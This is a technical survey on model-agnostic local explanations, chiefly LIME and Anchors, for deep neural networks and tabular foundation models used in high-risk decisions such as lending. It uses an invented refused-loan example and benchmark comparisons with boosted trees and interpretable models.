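# Model-agnostic local explanations for deep learning on tabular data in high-risk decisions

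## Tables, deep networks and the explanation of a single prediction

A model-agnostic local explanation is an account of why a predictive model gave a particular output, and an analyst can produce it just by feeding the model inputs and recording the outputs. Banks, hospitals and public agencies want such explanations because the models behind many of their decisions are too complicated to read directly, while the people affected want reasons and the law in some cases requires them. Most of these decisions use tabular data, such as credit files, test results or benefit claims. For years the strongest models for tables were ensembles of decision trees, and deep neural networks were secondary. That has changed since 2025, and explaining what a deep network did with a table row has become a practical problem.

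### Rows, features and scores

In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as income or the number of late payments. A row with d features is written x = (x₁, …, x_d), and a model is a function f that turns the row into a number, f(x). In lending, this number is a score. The lender approves the application if f(x) ≥ t, where t is the decision threshold, and refuses it otherwise. An explanation can address the score or the decision, and the two explanations can differ because a feature may lower an applicant's score a good deal without moving it across the threshold.

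Deep learning succeeds with images and text in large part because the order of pixels and words carries information. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, and a word takes part of its meaning from the words around it. The order of a table's columns carries no such information, so a lender can move the income column to the other end of the table without changing the data. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TabFM*, which describes Google's model for tables, that the rows have no order either, and that columns mix continuous numbers, where a small difference can matter, with categories that have no natural ranking, such as "self-employed" and "retired". Scales also differ from column to column, and what a column means depends on the dataset.

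Columns are also related to each other. People with high incomes tend to have high credit limits, and some columns are calculated from others, such as a debt-to-income ratio, which is debt payments divided by income. Changing the income in a row but not the ratio implies a different debt payment. If debt payments are also a column, the row becomes inconsistent. This is a particular problem for model-agnostic methods because they work by changing some of the cells and observing the output.

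The Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026) reports in *Seldon TFM family* that 21 of the 124 datasets in its own test suite have missing entries, with the share missing ranging from 0.01% to 63%. Models handle these gaps differently. Prior Labs (2026) explains in *TabPFN-3* that its model adds a flag to every empty cell, so the fact that a value is missing can itself change the prediction. Blanking out a cell therefore does not reliably show what such a model would have predicted without that feature.

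### Deep networks for tables

The oldest deep tabular model is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It turns the row into a list of numbers and passes the list through several layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known outcomes. Recent versions such as RealMLP and TabM keep this basic form and are hard to outperform.

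A second family uses the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) trace this line to the FT-Transformer of 2021. This model turns each feature into a vector and then uses attention, which lets each vector draw on the others with weights that depend on the row. Income can thus count differently for an applicant with heavy debts than for one with none, without anyone specifying that combination in advance.

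MLPs and column transformers both need training on the lender's own table. Tabular foundation models do not. The lender supplies a table D of past applicants with known outcomes, plus a new row x\*, and the network returns a probability q(y\* | x\*, D) for each possible outcome y\* in a single pass. No weight changes. The developers have done the training beforehand, usually on synthetic tables, each of which comes from a random graph whose columns are noisy functions of one another. They hide some of the outcomes in each table and adjust the network to make the average of −log q(y\* | x\*, D) on the hidden ones as small as possible. A network that did this perfectly would compute

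p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where φ is a possible process that could have generated the data. In words, it would average the predictions of all the processes in the training mix, giving more weight to those that fit the table at hand. How well this works on real loans depends on how much real loans resemble the synthetic tables.

TabPFN-3 first processes each column to capture how its values are distributed, then compresses each row into one vector, and finally compares the new row's vector with those of the labelled rows. For classification, it outputs a weighted average of the labelled rows' labels, with more weight on rows that it treats as similar to the new one.

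With an MLP, the function f being explained is the trained network, whereas with a foundation model, f(x) is q(approve | x, D) with D held fixed, so f includes the table D. A lender who adds last month's loans to D therefore changes f, even though the network stays the same, and earlier explanations may no longer apply.

### Deep models against boosted trees

The standard baseline for deep networks on tabular data is the gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual implementations.

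Boosted-tree models have fallen behind on TabArena, the best-known public benchmark. It has 51 datasets and ranks models by Elo, a rating that rises with the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, won more than 80% of its comparisons against tuned versions of the three tree packages. Google's TabFM then overtook it, with a classification rating of 1,769 against 1,642. Kong and colleagues list no boosted-tree model on its own among the top twelve for either classification or regression, though some of the twelve are automated systems that combine many models. By 16 November, two newer foundation models, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, held the top two places for classification.

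TabArena draws its test rows at random from the same pool as the training rows, which inflates every model's scores. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) assembled 142 datasets that include harder conditions: tables with up to a million rows, tests on later dates, and "grouped" tests, where the model must predict for a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. In their main comparison, at least one of the three foundation models was significantly better than every alternative on half the datasets and matched the best alternative on another fifth. But tuned trees and MLPs clearly won on 42 datasets. Of the properties the team examined, only grouped tests and having more than 100,000 training rows reliably predicted a foundation model's rank.

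Results on large tables conflict. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees with eight hours of tuning on 13 datasets of 100,000 to a million rows. Purucker and colleagues added the same model to their comparison on 22 large datasets and found it far behind. The two tests used different tables, and Prior Labs capped its tables at 200 features, which may account for part of the difference. It seems fair to lean towards the less favourable result, since several members of the *Beyond IID* team work at Prior Labs and two helped build TabPFN-3. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from Prior Labs, shows the successor model narrowing the gap. It ranks first overall on the *Beyond IID* datasets, though tuned MLPs still lead on grouped, time-ordered and large data. An MLP is also a deep network, so a lender who avoids foundation models in those cases may still end up with an opaque model.

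On medical data, deep networks and tree-based methods are closer to even. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. The ten best by average rank were five foundation models, two MLP-type networks and three tree-based methods (CatBoost, LightGBM and xRFM), with no statistically significant differences among them. The comparison included TabPFN-2.5 but not TabPFN-3 or TabFM, which are among the strongest foundation models. TabPFN-3 has mixed results on medical data. In a results table in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), it scores higher than XGBoost on small diabetes and heart-disease datasets but lower on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792).

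Trees also predict much faster, which matters because a model-agnostic method may need thousands of predictions to explain a single case. In *TabBioMed*, a thousand predictions took LightGBM a median of 0.02 seconds and TabPFN-2.5 about 71 seconds. TabPFN-3 processes the labelled table once and stores the result, which makes later queries ten to a thousand times faster.

The closest evidence to the loan example is a comparison by Baesens and colleagues of 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (guessing gives 0.5). TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764, and CatBoost, the best conventional method, averaged 0.750. TabPFN-3's advantage shrank with more data, from 0.700 against 0.677 at 750 loans to 0.763 against 0.754 at 30,000, so a large lender would see a small gain.

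AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, but a lender's cut-off applies to the score itself. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, so a lender using a cut-off at a fixed default risk would approve somewhat more loans than intended unless it corrected the scores first. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested the newer TabPFN-3.5 on simulated patients with known true risks. The model's estimates were about as close to the true risks as those of a penalised logistic regression in 44 of 48 scenarios, and closer in the other four, which all had few patients and rare events.

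Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, searched hundreds of dataset properties for one that would predict whether neural networks or trees would perform better on TabArena. None passed their statistical checks, although 51 datasets may be too few to find one. For now, an institution has to try both on its own data, and quite often a deep model will perform better.

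### Kinds of explanation

Three distinctions help to place the methods that follow.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, for example that late payments affect scores more than income does across all applicants. A local explanation describes a single case. The two can differ and both be correct. Late payments may matter most overall but play no part in the refusal of an applicant who has never paid late.

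Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model has a form that shows how it reaches each output, such as a short list of rules or a sum of curves with one curve per feature. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the model is built, and it can describe the model incorrectly.

Finally, a post-hoc method may be model-specific or model-agnostic. Model-specific methods use the model's internals. For a neural network, one can compute how fast the output changes with each input, and for TabPFN-3, one could look up which past applicants received the most weight in the final average. A model-agnostic method needs only f(x) for the rows x the analyst chooses. The same code can therefore run on an MLP, a foundation model or boosted trees, and a lender can change models and keep its explanation procedure.

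### A refused loan application

One small example, with invented numbers, illustrates all the methods. A lender scores applications with a deep tabular model and approves those that score at least 0.50. An applicant has a low income (I), a high debt-to-income ratio (D) and a record of late payments (L). A reference applicant, used for comparison, has none of these. Each of these three values in the reference applicant's row can be kept or replaced with the applicant's, which gives eight combinations, and the model scores each one.

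| Values taken from the applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 0.80 | Approve |
| I | 0.70 | Approve |
| D | 0.65 | Approve |
| L | 0.55 | Approve |
| I and D | 0.45 | Refuse |
| I and L | 0.45 | Refuse |
| D and L | 0.40 | Refuse |
| I, D and L (the applicant) | 0.30 | Refuse |

The applicant scores 0.30 and the lender refuses the loan. The reference applicant scores 0.50 higher, and it is natural to ask how much of that gap comes from income. The answer depends on which other problems are already present. In the table, low income alone lowers the reference applicant's score by 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.70. If the debt ratio is already high, low income lowers the score by 0.20, from 0.65 to 0.45. Any two of the three problems are enough for a refusal, but one alone is not.

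Six of the eight rows mix values from two people, and the model scores them even though its training data may include nothing similar. The row with D alone, for instance, combines the reference applicant's comfortable income with the applicant's high debt ratio, which describes someone whose debts might be far larger than either person's.

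## Why explain a model through its inputs and outputs alone

Working only from queries is an odd restriction for a lender that owns its model and could look inside it. The case for accepting it rests on four premises:

1. A deep model predicts better than simpler models in settings where errors are costly.
2. Its internals are either unavailable or yield no usable reasons.
3. Each decision needs reasons.
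4. Queries can yield reasons that are true of the model.

If the first premise fails, an institution should use a simpler model and explain its decisions directly from that model. If the second fails, it should examine the network's internals. This section covers the evidence on these two premises, and later sections test the other two.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

Many people who need an explanation cannot inspect the network. A lender that rents a model through an API, for example, can only send in rows of data and receive predictions. A vendor can also keep the weights as a trade secret, though EU law limits this secrecy in credit decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company. People deciding whether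 to go outdoors could see the reading but not how it was calculated.

An auditor with full access to a model's internals may still prefer to query it. For example, a regulator might want to compare three lenders, one using boosted trees, one an MLP and one a foundation model. The trees have split points, the MLP has layers of weights, and the foundation model has weights on past applicants, so their internals share no common quantity. If the regulator sends the same rows to all three models, the answers are in the same units.

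For tree models, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, by following the splits in each tree. It is fast and exact because a tree cuts the table into a finite number of boxes and gives every row in a box the same output. A neural network has no such boxes, so a lender that moves from XGBoost to a deep model loses TreeSHAP and has to estimate the values from many queries to the model. This can be much slower. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) timed two model-agnostic methods on a predictor built around a foundation model. LIME took about 15 seconds per case and KernelSHAP about 54.

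### Gradients and attention weights

An analyst who has the network's weights might start with the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output changes with feature j. For the refused loan applicant, the gradient for income measures how much the score would change if income were very slightly higher.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an input, but a category can't change by a small amount. There is nothing between "retired" and "self-employed", yet a network needs numbers as input. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes how TabPFN v2 first converts categories into numeric codes and normalises every column. If "retired" has code 2, the gradient describes a move towards 2.1, which doesn't correspond to any employment status. Even for columns that were numeric to begin with, the gradient refers to the processed column, and the analyst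 has to translate it back.

The output of a deep network can also fluctuate with very small changes in its inputs. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* that an exact gradient often picks up this local noise instead of the broader trend. The trend is more useful to an applicant, who wants to know how a raise of a few thousand euros, rather than a few cents, would affect the decision.

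Attention weights record how strongly a transformer combines one vector with another. A large weight on late payments could count as a reason only if each vector stood for one column, which is not the case in several current models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, inherited from the openly available foundation model TabICLv2. The vector at position j mixes the columns at positions j, j+1 and j+3. The model also combines several predictions made with the columns in different random orders, so income shares its vector with different columns each time and no single attention weight belongs to it.

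### What researchers have found inside TabPFN

A large attention weight may not matter to the prediction. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, tested this on the regression version of TabPFN-2.5. Each of the model's 18 layers has three attention heads for combining features, and each head computes its own set of attention weights. The team gave the model synthetic tables whose outcomes followed a known formula, such as y = a·b + c, then disabled one head at a time and measured how far the predictions moved. Two heads in the first layer concentrated their attention about equally sharply, but disabling one moved the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of any other head, while disabling the other did almost nothing.

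On a table with 50 features and a different formula, the important head had its largest effect near the end of the network instead of in the first layer. An analyst who finds the layer that combines features for one table therefore cannot rely on it being the same layer for the next.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a known quantity from a network's hidden values. On the formula z = a·b + c, a linear probe could recover the product a·b from the middle layers of TabPFN v2, but less well from later layers, as the network formed its final answer. This is good evidence that the network computes in steps a person could follow, at least for simple arithmetic.

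However, their probes did not carry over from one table to another. The team created many tables of the form z = αx + βy, fitted TabPFN to each one separately, and tried to read α and β with a single probe. It performed poorly, apparently because the network encoded the coefficients differently for each table. The probe worked when they merged the tables into one and added a column indicating which coefficients applied, but they suspect it was partly detecting which group a row came from. For a lender that regularly adds loans to the table, a probe that works this month may not work next month.

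Both studies are far from explaining a decision about one person. The researchers knew what to look for because they already knew the formula, but nobody knows the formula behind loan defaults. A refused applicant would also learn nothing from a statement about which head mattered in which layer. The second premise seems to hold for now, at least for foundation models used as published. Some researchers have built deep models that use the internals differently, discussed below.

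### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against the whole approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

The argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the model. The applicant, doctor or judge cannot tell whether the two differ in the case at hand. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is itself the explanation.

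The other half of the argument is that if an interpretable model predicts equally well, the institution gains nothing by accepting explanations that may be wrong. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* argues that for high-stakes decisions, one should always try to build an interpretable model that matches the opaque one, and that most people never try. This argument is hard to dismiss because it only requires the institution to check whether an interpretable model can do as well, even if sometimes none can.

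*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that explanations can be wrong. The study applied LIME to an interpretable model whose exact feature importances were known. Only about six of the ten features LIME ranked as most important were in the true top ten, and more sampling did not help. KernelSHAP came closer as the number of samples grew.

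### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

The usual interpretable competitor is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which Microsoft Research developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its prediction as a plain sum of feature contributions, which makes the explanation of a single case exact. In its common form, an EBM computes

f(x) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

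where each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fⱼₖ is a surface for a selected pair of features. For classification, the sum usually passes through a final function that turns it into a probability.

In the loan example, a model of this form with three one-feature terms and three pair terms, added directly to give the score, can match all eight scores in the table to within 0.013 and makes the same eight decisions. Without the pair terms, the best least-squares fit gives a score of exactly 0.50 to the applicant with a low income, a high debt ratio and no late payments, so it would grant a loan that the deep model refuses.

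Real tables have many more features, and EBMs now trail the leading models on them by a wide margin on average. In the late-October 2026 TabArena standings that Cheng and colleagues report, the best EBM is rated 1,254, the best version of CatBoost 1,400, and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, 1,957. *TabPFN-3* explains that a 400-point lead on this scale corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons, so CatBoost should beat the best EBM about 70% of the time, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it about 98% of the time.

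Winning often is not the same as winning by much, so TabArena also reports "improvability". For a model with error e on a dataset where the best method has error e_best, this is

100% × (e − e_best) / e,

averaged over all datasets. It comes to 20.6% for the EBM, 16.7% for CatBoost and 3.3% for LimiX-2, the foundation model with the lowest figure. If error means 1 minus the AUC, then an EBM with an AUC of 0.80 on a dataset with this average gap would be competing against a best method with about 0.84. That is a substantial difference, though it somewhat exaggerates what a lender could gain, since the best method varies by dataset and nobody knows it beforehand.

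Most of this gap is new. When *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, the top neural network in its ranking, RealMLP, led LightGBM by only 37 points. Rudin was writing in 2018, when the strongest opaque models were mostly tree ensembles, and an EBM still scores fairly close to those.

On some high-stakes data the gap almost disappears. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used a US health survey of 442,067 people to compare ten models at predicting who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. They decided in advance to treat AUC differences below 0.005 as negligible. The best model, the foundation model TabICL, had an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.843 for the EBM and 0.841 for plain logistic regression. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

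The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Two features, a previous diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, were largely consequences of heart trouble and no use for early screening. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, ten times the difference between the best and worst models. This is only one survey, and the foundation models tested, TabICL and TabPFN v2, are well behind the current leaders. Still, logistic regression came so close to the best model that there may have been little room for a better one to improve.

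Credit seems to fall in between. Baesens and colleagues showed that TabPFN-3's advantage over CatBoost shrinks to about 0.01 AUC with 30,000 loans. The first premise is therefore true on average, but we can't rely on it in any particular case.

### Deep models that produce their own reasons

A lender might hope to avoid the choice by using a deep model that is interpretable by design. Several such models now produce reasons, in quite different ways.

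The method from Eisenberg and colleagues, TICL³, uses a foundation model to build a small linear model for each applicant. TabICLv2 first predicts an outcome for every row in the training table, without seeing that row's own label. TICL³ fits one linear model to these predictions across the whole table. For a new applicant, it finds the 400 past applicants that TabICLv2 represents most similarly, giving closer ones more weight, and fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on them. The applicant's score is then

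b + Σ (pⱼ + δⱼ)(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ),

where pⱼ is the shared weight for feature j, δⱼ is the local correction, x̄ⱼ is the feature's average and b is a baseline. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a different approach, KernelICL, which explains a prediction through the similar training cases behind it, much as doctors and lawyers compare a case with earlier ones. A refused loan applicant would learn which past borrowers influenced the decision, but not which shared features mattered.

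Eisenberg and colleagues tested both kinds of model on four benchmark collections, using at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. The figures are mean accuracy.

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| TICL³ | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| KernelICL (Gaussian) | 0.826 | 0.875 | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| EBM | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.825 |
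| CatBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.738 | 0.780 |

TICL³ scores between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points below TabICLv2 and beats both the EBM and CatBoost on all four collections. The loss is small, but part of the calculation stays hidden. The contributions do not show why TabICLv2 treated those 400 applicants as similar, or how a feature affected the fitted weights. A postcode could have a weight of zero and still help determine the applicant's neighbours. The explanation would then list no contribution from postcode, even though a different postcode might have changed the score. The hidden part also has a large effect on accuracy. On ten datasets, adding the local correction raised accuracy from 76% to 90%.

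Mesomorphic networks skip the search for neighbours. A neural network reads the row and outputs a set of weights for that row alone, and the prediction is

f(x) = w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x) xⱼ.

This looks like an ordinary linear model with a contribution wⱼ(x)xⱼ from each feature. Hammer and colleagues show that the contributions can be completely false. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂ and a row has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, so y = 14. The network can output the correct weights, 1 and 3, but it can also output 7 and 0. Both give 14, so a correct prediction does not guarantee correct weights. The usual penalty on the size of the weights does not solve this and can lead a network to put the whole prediction in a single term. In one experiment, a network trained with that penalty predicted almost perfectly, but it gave two important features weights near zero, and nearly the whole prediction came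 from w₀(x).

Their remedy, local fidelity regularization, adds a penalty during training. It creates artificial neighbours x̃ between the row and similar rows, and penalises the average of

[f(x̃) − w₀(x) − Σ wⱼ(x) x̃ⱼ]².

The weights for one row must also predict the full network's outputs for nearby inputs. In the same experiment, this requirement brought the two weights to 0.66 and 0.91, close to the true effects of 0.67 and 0.90. However, the corrected network's average AUC across seven real datasets was 0.818, below CatBoost's 0.829 and logistic regression's 0.820. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, it tied with logistic regression at 0.784, so a lender with those results would have little reason to use a neural network.

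*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) presents XNNTab, a model whose predictions are explained with rules. It starts with a small MLP whose last hidden layer holds 32 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express data using few active parts, turns these into 64 new features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. To interpret each feature, a separate program takes the training rows that activate it strongly and searches for a rule that describes them, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under, with less than 12 years of education".

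In predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, XNNTab was as accurate as an ordinary MLP (0.850), while an ordinary decision tree reached 0.851 and XGBoost did slightly better at 0.869. On a second dataset, about bank customers who leave, XNNTab matched XGBoost at 0.861. But about 30 features are active for a typical person, so one explanation requires reading about 30 rules. Some rules also cover less than half of the people who activate the feature, so a feature can raise or lower someone's score even though its rule does not apply to them.

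### Replies to Rudin

Defenders of post-hoc methods can first cite the current figures. If a foundation model makes noticeably fewer mistakes than an EBM, insisting on the EBM also harms people, such as patients whose illness it misses. This argument holds only if there is evidence of such a difference on the data in question, and it would fail on the heart-attack survey.

They can also argue that interpretable deep models still have the problem. The mesomorphic network's contributions added up exactly to its prediction but were still false. In TICL³, the choice of neighbours is opaque instead of the final score. Eisenberg and colleagues also built four synthetic tasks in which they knew which features determined each case's outcome, and found that post-hoc methods identified those features better than TICL³ did. LIME, applied to TabICLv2, averaged 0.71 out of 1 and KernelSHAP 0.60, while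 TICL³ averaged 0.54. However, the test measures whether a method finds the features behind the data, and the model may have used different ones.

Rudin's point that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere is strongest against explanations that claim to summarise the model. It does not apply to a narrow claim that someone can check with a single query. In the loan example, it is exactly true that the model would have given the applicant 0.45 without the late payments and with everything else the same, so the lender would still have refused. Whether enough such statements add up to a useful reason is a question about the fourth premise.

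The most convincing reply to Rudin's argument for interpretable models is that a regulator, a court or a rejected applicant cannot choose the model and has to deal with whichever one the institution used. Her argument still mostly holds for the institution itself. Fitting an EBM takes little effort, and a lender that has not tried one on its own loans cannot say what its deep model gains in exchange for explanations that may be wrong.

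## Simple models and rules fitted around one case

One query to the model gives one fact, such as that the refused applicant would have scored 0.45 without the late payments. A reader needs a summary of many such facts. One way to produce it is to query the model on many rows similar to the applicant's and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate's weights or rules serve as the explanation.

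### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known surrogate method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented it for text and images in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and the public software also supports tabular data.

LIME creates altered versions z of the applicant's row x and describes each one with a list z′ of ones and zeros. In the loan example, a one means that the altered row keeps the applicant's value for a feature, and a zero means that it has the reference applicant's value. The surrogate g turns this list into a predicted score. LIME looks for the g that minimises

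Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered rows. The first term measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the model's scores. The weight π(z) makes errors count more on rows close to the applicant's, and it comes from a kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. With a small width, only very similar rows matter.

The second term, Ω(g), keeps the explanation short. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of the ones and zeros, and Ω rules out any sum with more than K non-zero weights, so the reader gets at most K reasons. Finding the best K features would take too long, so LIME picks K features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

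The tabular version adds some choices of its own. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe its default procedure for numerical columns:

1. Split each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds a quarter of the rows.
2. Create 5,000 artificial rows. For each column, pick one of the four bins at random and draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin.
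3. Query the model on every artificial row.
4. For each column, record a one if the artificial value lies in the applicant's bin and a zero if it does not.
5. Weight each row by exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is its number of zeros and ν is the kernel width.
6. Fit a linear model to the scores, with a light penalty on large weights, and report the largest weights.

For a categorical column, a 1 means that the category matches the applicant's. The reasons refer to ranges or categories, for example that an income below €22,000 lowered the score by 0.12. LIME samples each column separately and ignores correlations between columns, so some artificial rows describe people who could not exist.

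### LIME on the refused loan

The loan example has only eight possible rows, so LIME can use all of them without sampling. This table shows the fitted weights for low income (I), a high debt ratio (D) and late payments (L) at different kernel widths.

| Kernel width | Weight of a row with one value changed | I | D | L | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (all rows equal) | 1.00 | −0.125 | −0.175 | −0.225 | 0.275 |
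| 1.30 (software default) | 0.74 | −0.124 | −0.174 | −0.217 | 0.279 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.110 | −0.160 | −0.172 | 0.297 |
| Close to zero | Close to 0 | −0.100 | −0.150 | −0.150 | 0.300 |

With equal weights, late payments are clearly the main reason. The surrogate also fits well, with an R² of 0.975, so it accounts for 97.5% of the variation in the eight scores. However, low income lowers the score by 0.20 in one situation and by 0.10 in the other three, and the surrogate's value of 0.125 is only the average. The surrogate is the same fit as the sum without pair terms in the previous section, which gets one of the eight decisions wrong.

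As the kernel narrows, the fit comes to depend only on the applicant's row and the three rows with one value changed, so the surrogate's weights approach the exact effects of those single changes. Replacing the applicant's income with the reference value raises the score from 0.30 to 0.40, while replacing either the debt ratio or the late payments raises it to 0.45. Debt and late payments now tie, so a lender naming one main reason would have to choose between them arbitrarily. The narrow surrogate gets all eight decisions right, although it gives the reference applicant 0.70 instead of 0.80.

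Both sets of weights are valid. The wide kernel averages over many combinations of problems, while the narrow one shows what a single change would do for this applicant. But someone who reads only "late payments: −0.22" can't tell which of these effects LIME measured.

The choice of kernel width matters even more if the lender explains the decision instead of the score, coding a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The applicant's row and the three nearest rows are all refusals, so a very narrow kernel gives every feature a weight of zero, and the explanation contains no reasons for the refusal. If all rows count equally, each of the three features gets a weight of 0.5, and the explanation contains three equal reasons.

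### What kernel width and bins do to the weights

An explanation method should give sensible results on a model that people already understand. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, checked this for a simplified version of tabular LIME that measures distances between actual values instead of counting bins. They proved that on a linear model, each LIME weight is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so features the model ignores get a weight of about zero.

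The constant of proportionality differs between features, though. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and the table had eight other columns that the model did not use. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the two active features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, even though their coefficients in the model are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

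In *Looking Deeper*, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the standard version does not have this particular fault. With enough artificial rows, its weight for feature j of a linear model is

βⱼ = λⱼ (m_own − m_other),

where λⱼ is the model's slope, m_own is the mean artificial value in the applicant's bin, and m_other is the average of the means in the other bins. The kernel width does not appear in the formula.

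LIME's bins can give a feature zero weight even when the model uses it. Suppose the four income bins have means of €15,000, €30,000, €40,000 and €75,000, and each extra €1,000 raises the model's score by 0.002. LIME then gives income a weight of −0.067 in the lowest bin, −0.027 in the second and +0.093 in the highest. In the third bin the weight is zero, because €40,000 is also the average of the other three means. That zero can reasonably be read as saying that the applicant's income neither helps nor hurts compared with other incomes, but it would mislead a reader who concluded that the model ignores income. In one of the paper's experiments, using five bins instead of four reduced all ten of LIME's weights for a linear model to about zero.

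LIME's sampling and its ones and zeros depend only on which bins the applicant falls into, so two people in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation. If one scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the lender approves one and refuses the other, yet both get the same reasons from LIME. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a quartile can get quite different explanations.

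The kernel width has no effect on linear models or, by the same mathematics, on any model that is a sum of one-feature curves. It matters only when features interact, as income and debt do in the loan example, but capturing interactions is one of the main reasons to use a deep network. On a non-linear model of wine quality, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the weight of one feature changed sign as they varied the width, so the same feature could appear as a reason for or against. This can happen when a feature raises the score near the case but lowers it elsewhere. The weights in the loan example cannot change sign, because each problem lowers the score in every combination.

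There is no agreed width either. For a table with d columns, *Looking Deeper* gives the default as √(0.75d), but *lime tabular*, a copy of the source code, gives it as 0.75√d. The default in the R version is √d, according to LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*. With 20 columns, these defaults are 3.9, 3.4 and 4.5.

In normal use, LIME's explanations are much less local than its name suggests, because the neighbourhoods it uses are wide. With a kernel width of 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns, an artificial row that differs from the applicant in every column still gets 41% of the weight of a row that matches in every column, however many columns there are. Close matches are also very rare. With four bins per column and 20 columns, an artificial row shares five bins with the applicant on average, and the chance of sharing all 20 is about one in a trillion.

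Garreau and von Luxburg still consider the default width satisfactory, because very small widths cause other problems. In their experiments, the weights shrank towards zero as the width did, and they proved that LIME needs far more artificial rows to produce stable explanations when the width is small. Adding rows reduces random differences between runs but doesn't help with choosing the width.

### Anchors

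A list of weights also doesn't show which other applicants it applies to. The *Anchors* page in the documentation of Alibi, an open-source explanation library, presents this as a key shortcoming of LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had started on the problem in 2016 with *Nothing Else Matters*, which proposed judging an explanation by how often people think it lets them predict the model's behaviour, how often those predictions are right, and how much effort they take.

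Their answer was the anchor, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define as a rule that is almost always sufficient for the model's decision. "Debt ratio above 40% and at least one late payment" would be an anchor for the refusal if nearly every row satisfying it led to a refusal, whatever its other values. Two quantities describe a rule A:

precision(A) = P(the model makes the same decision on z as on x, given that z satisfies A)

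coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

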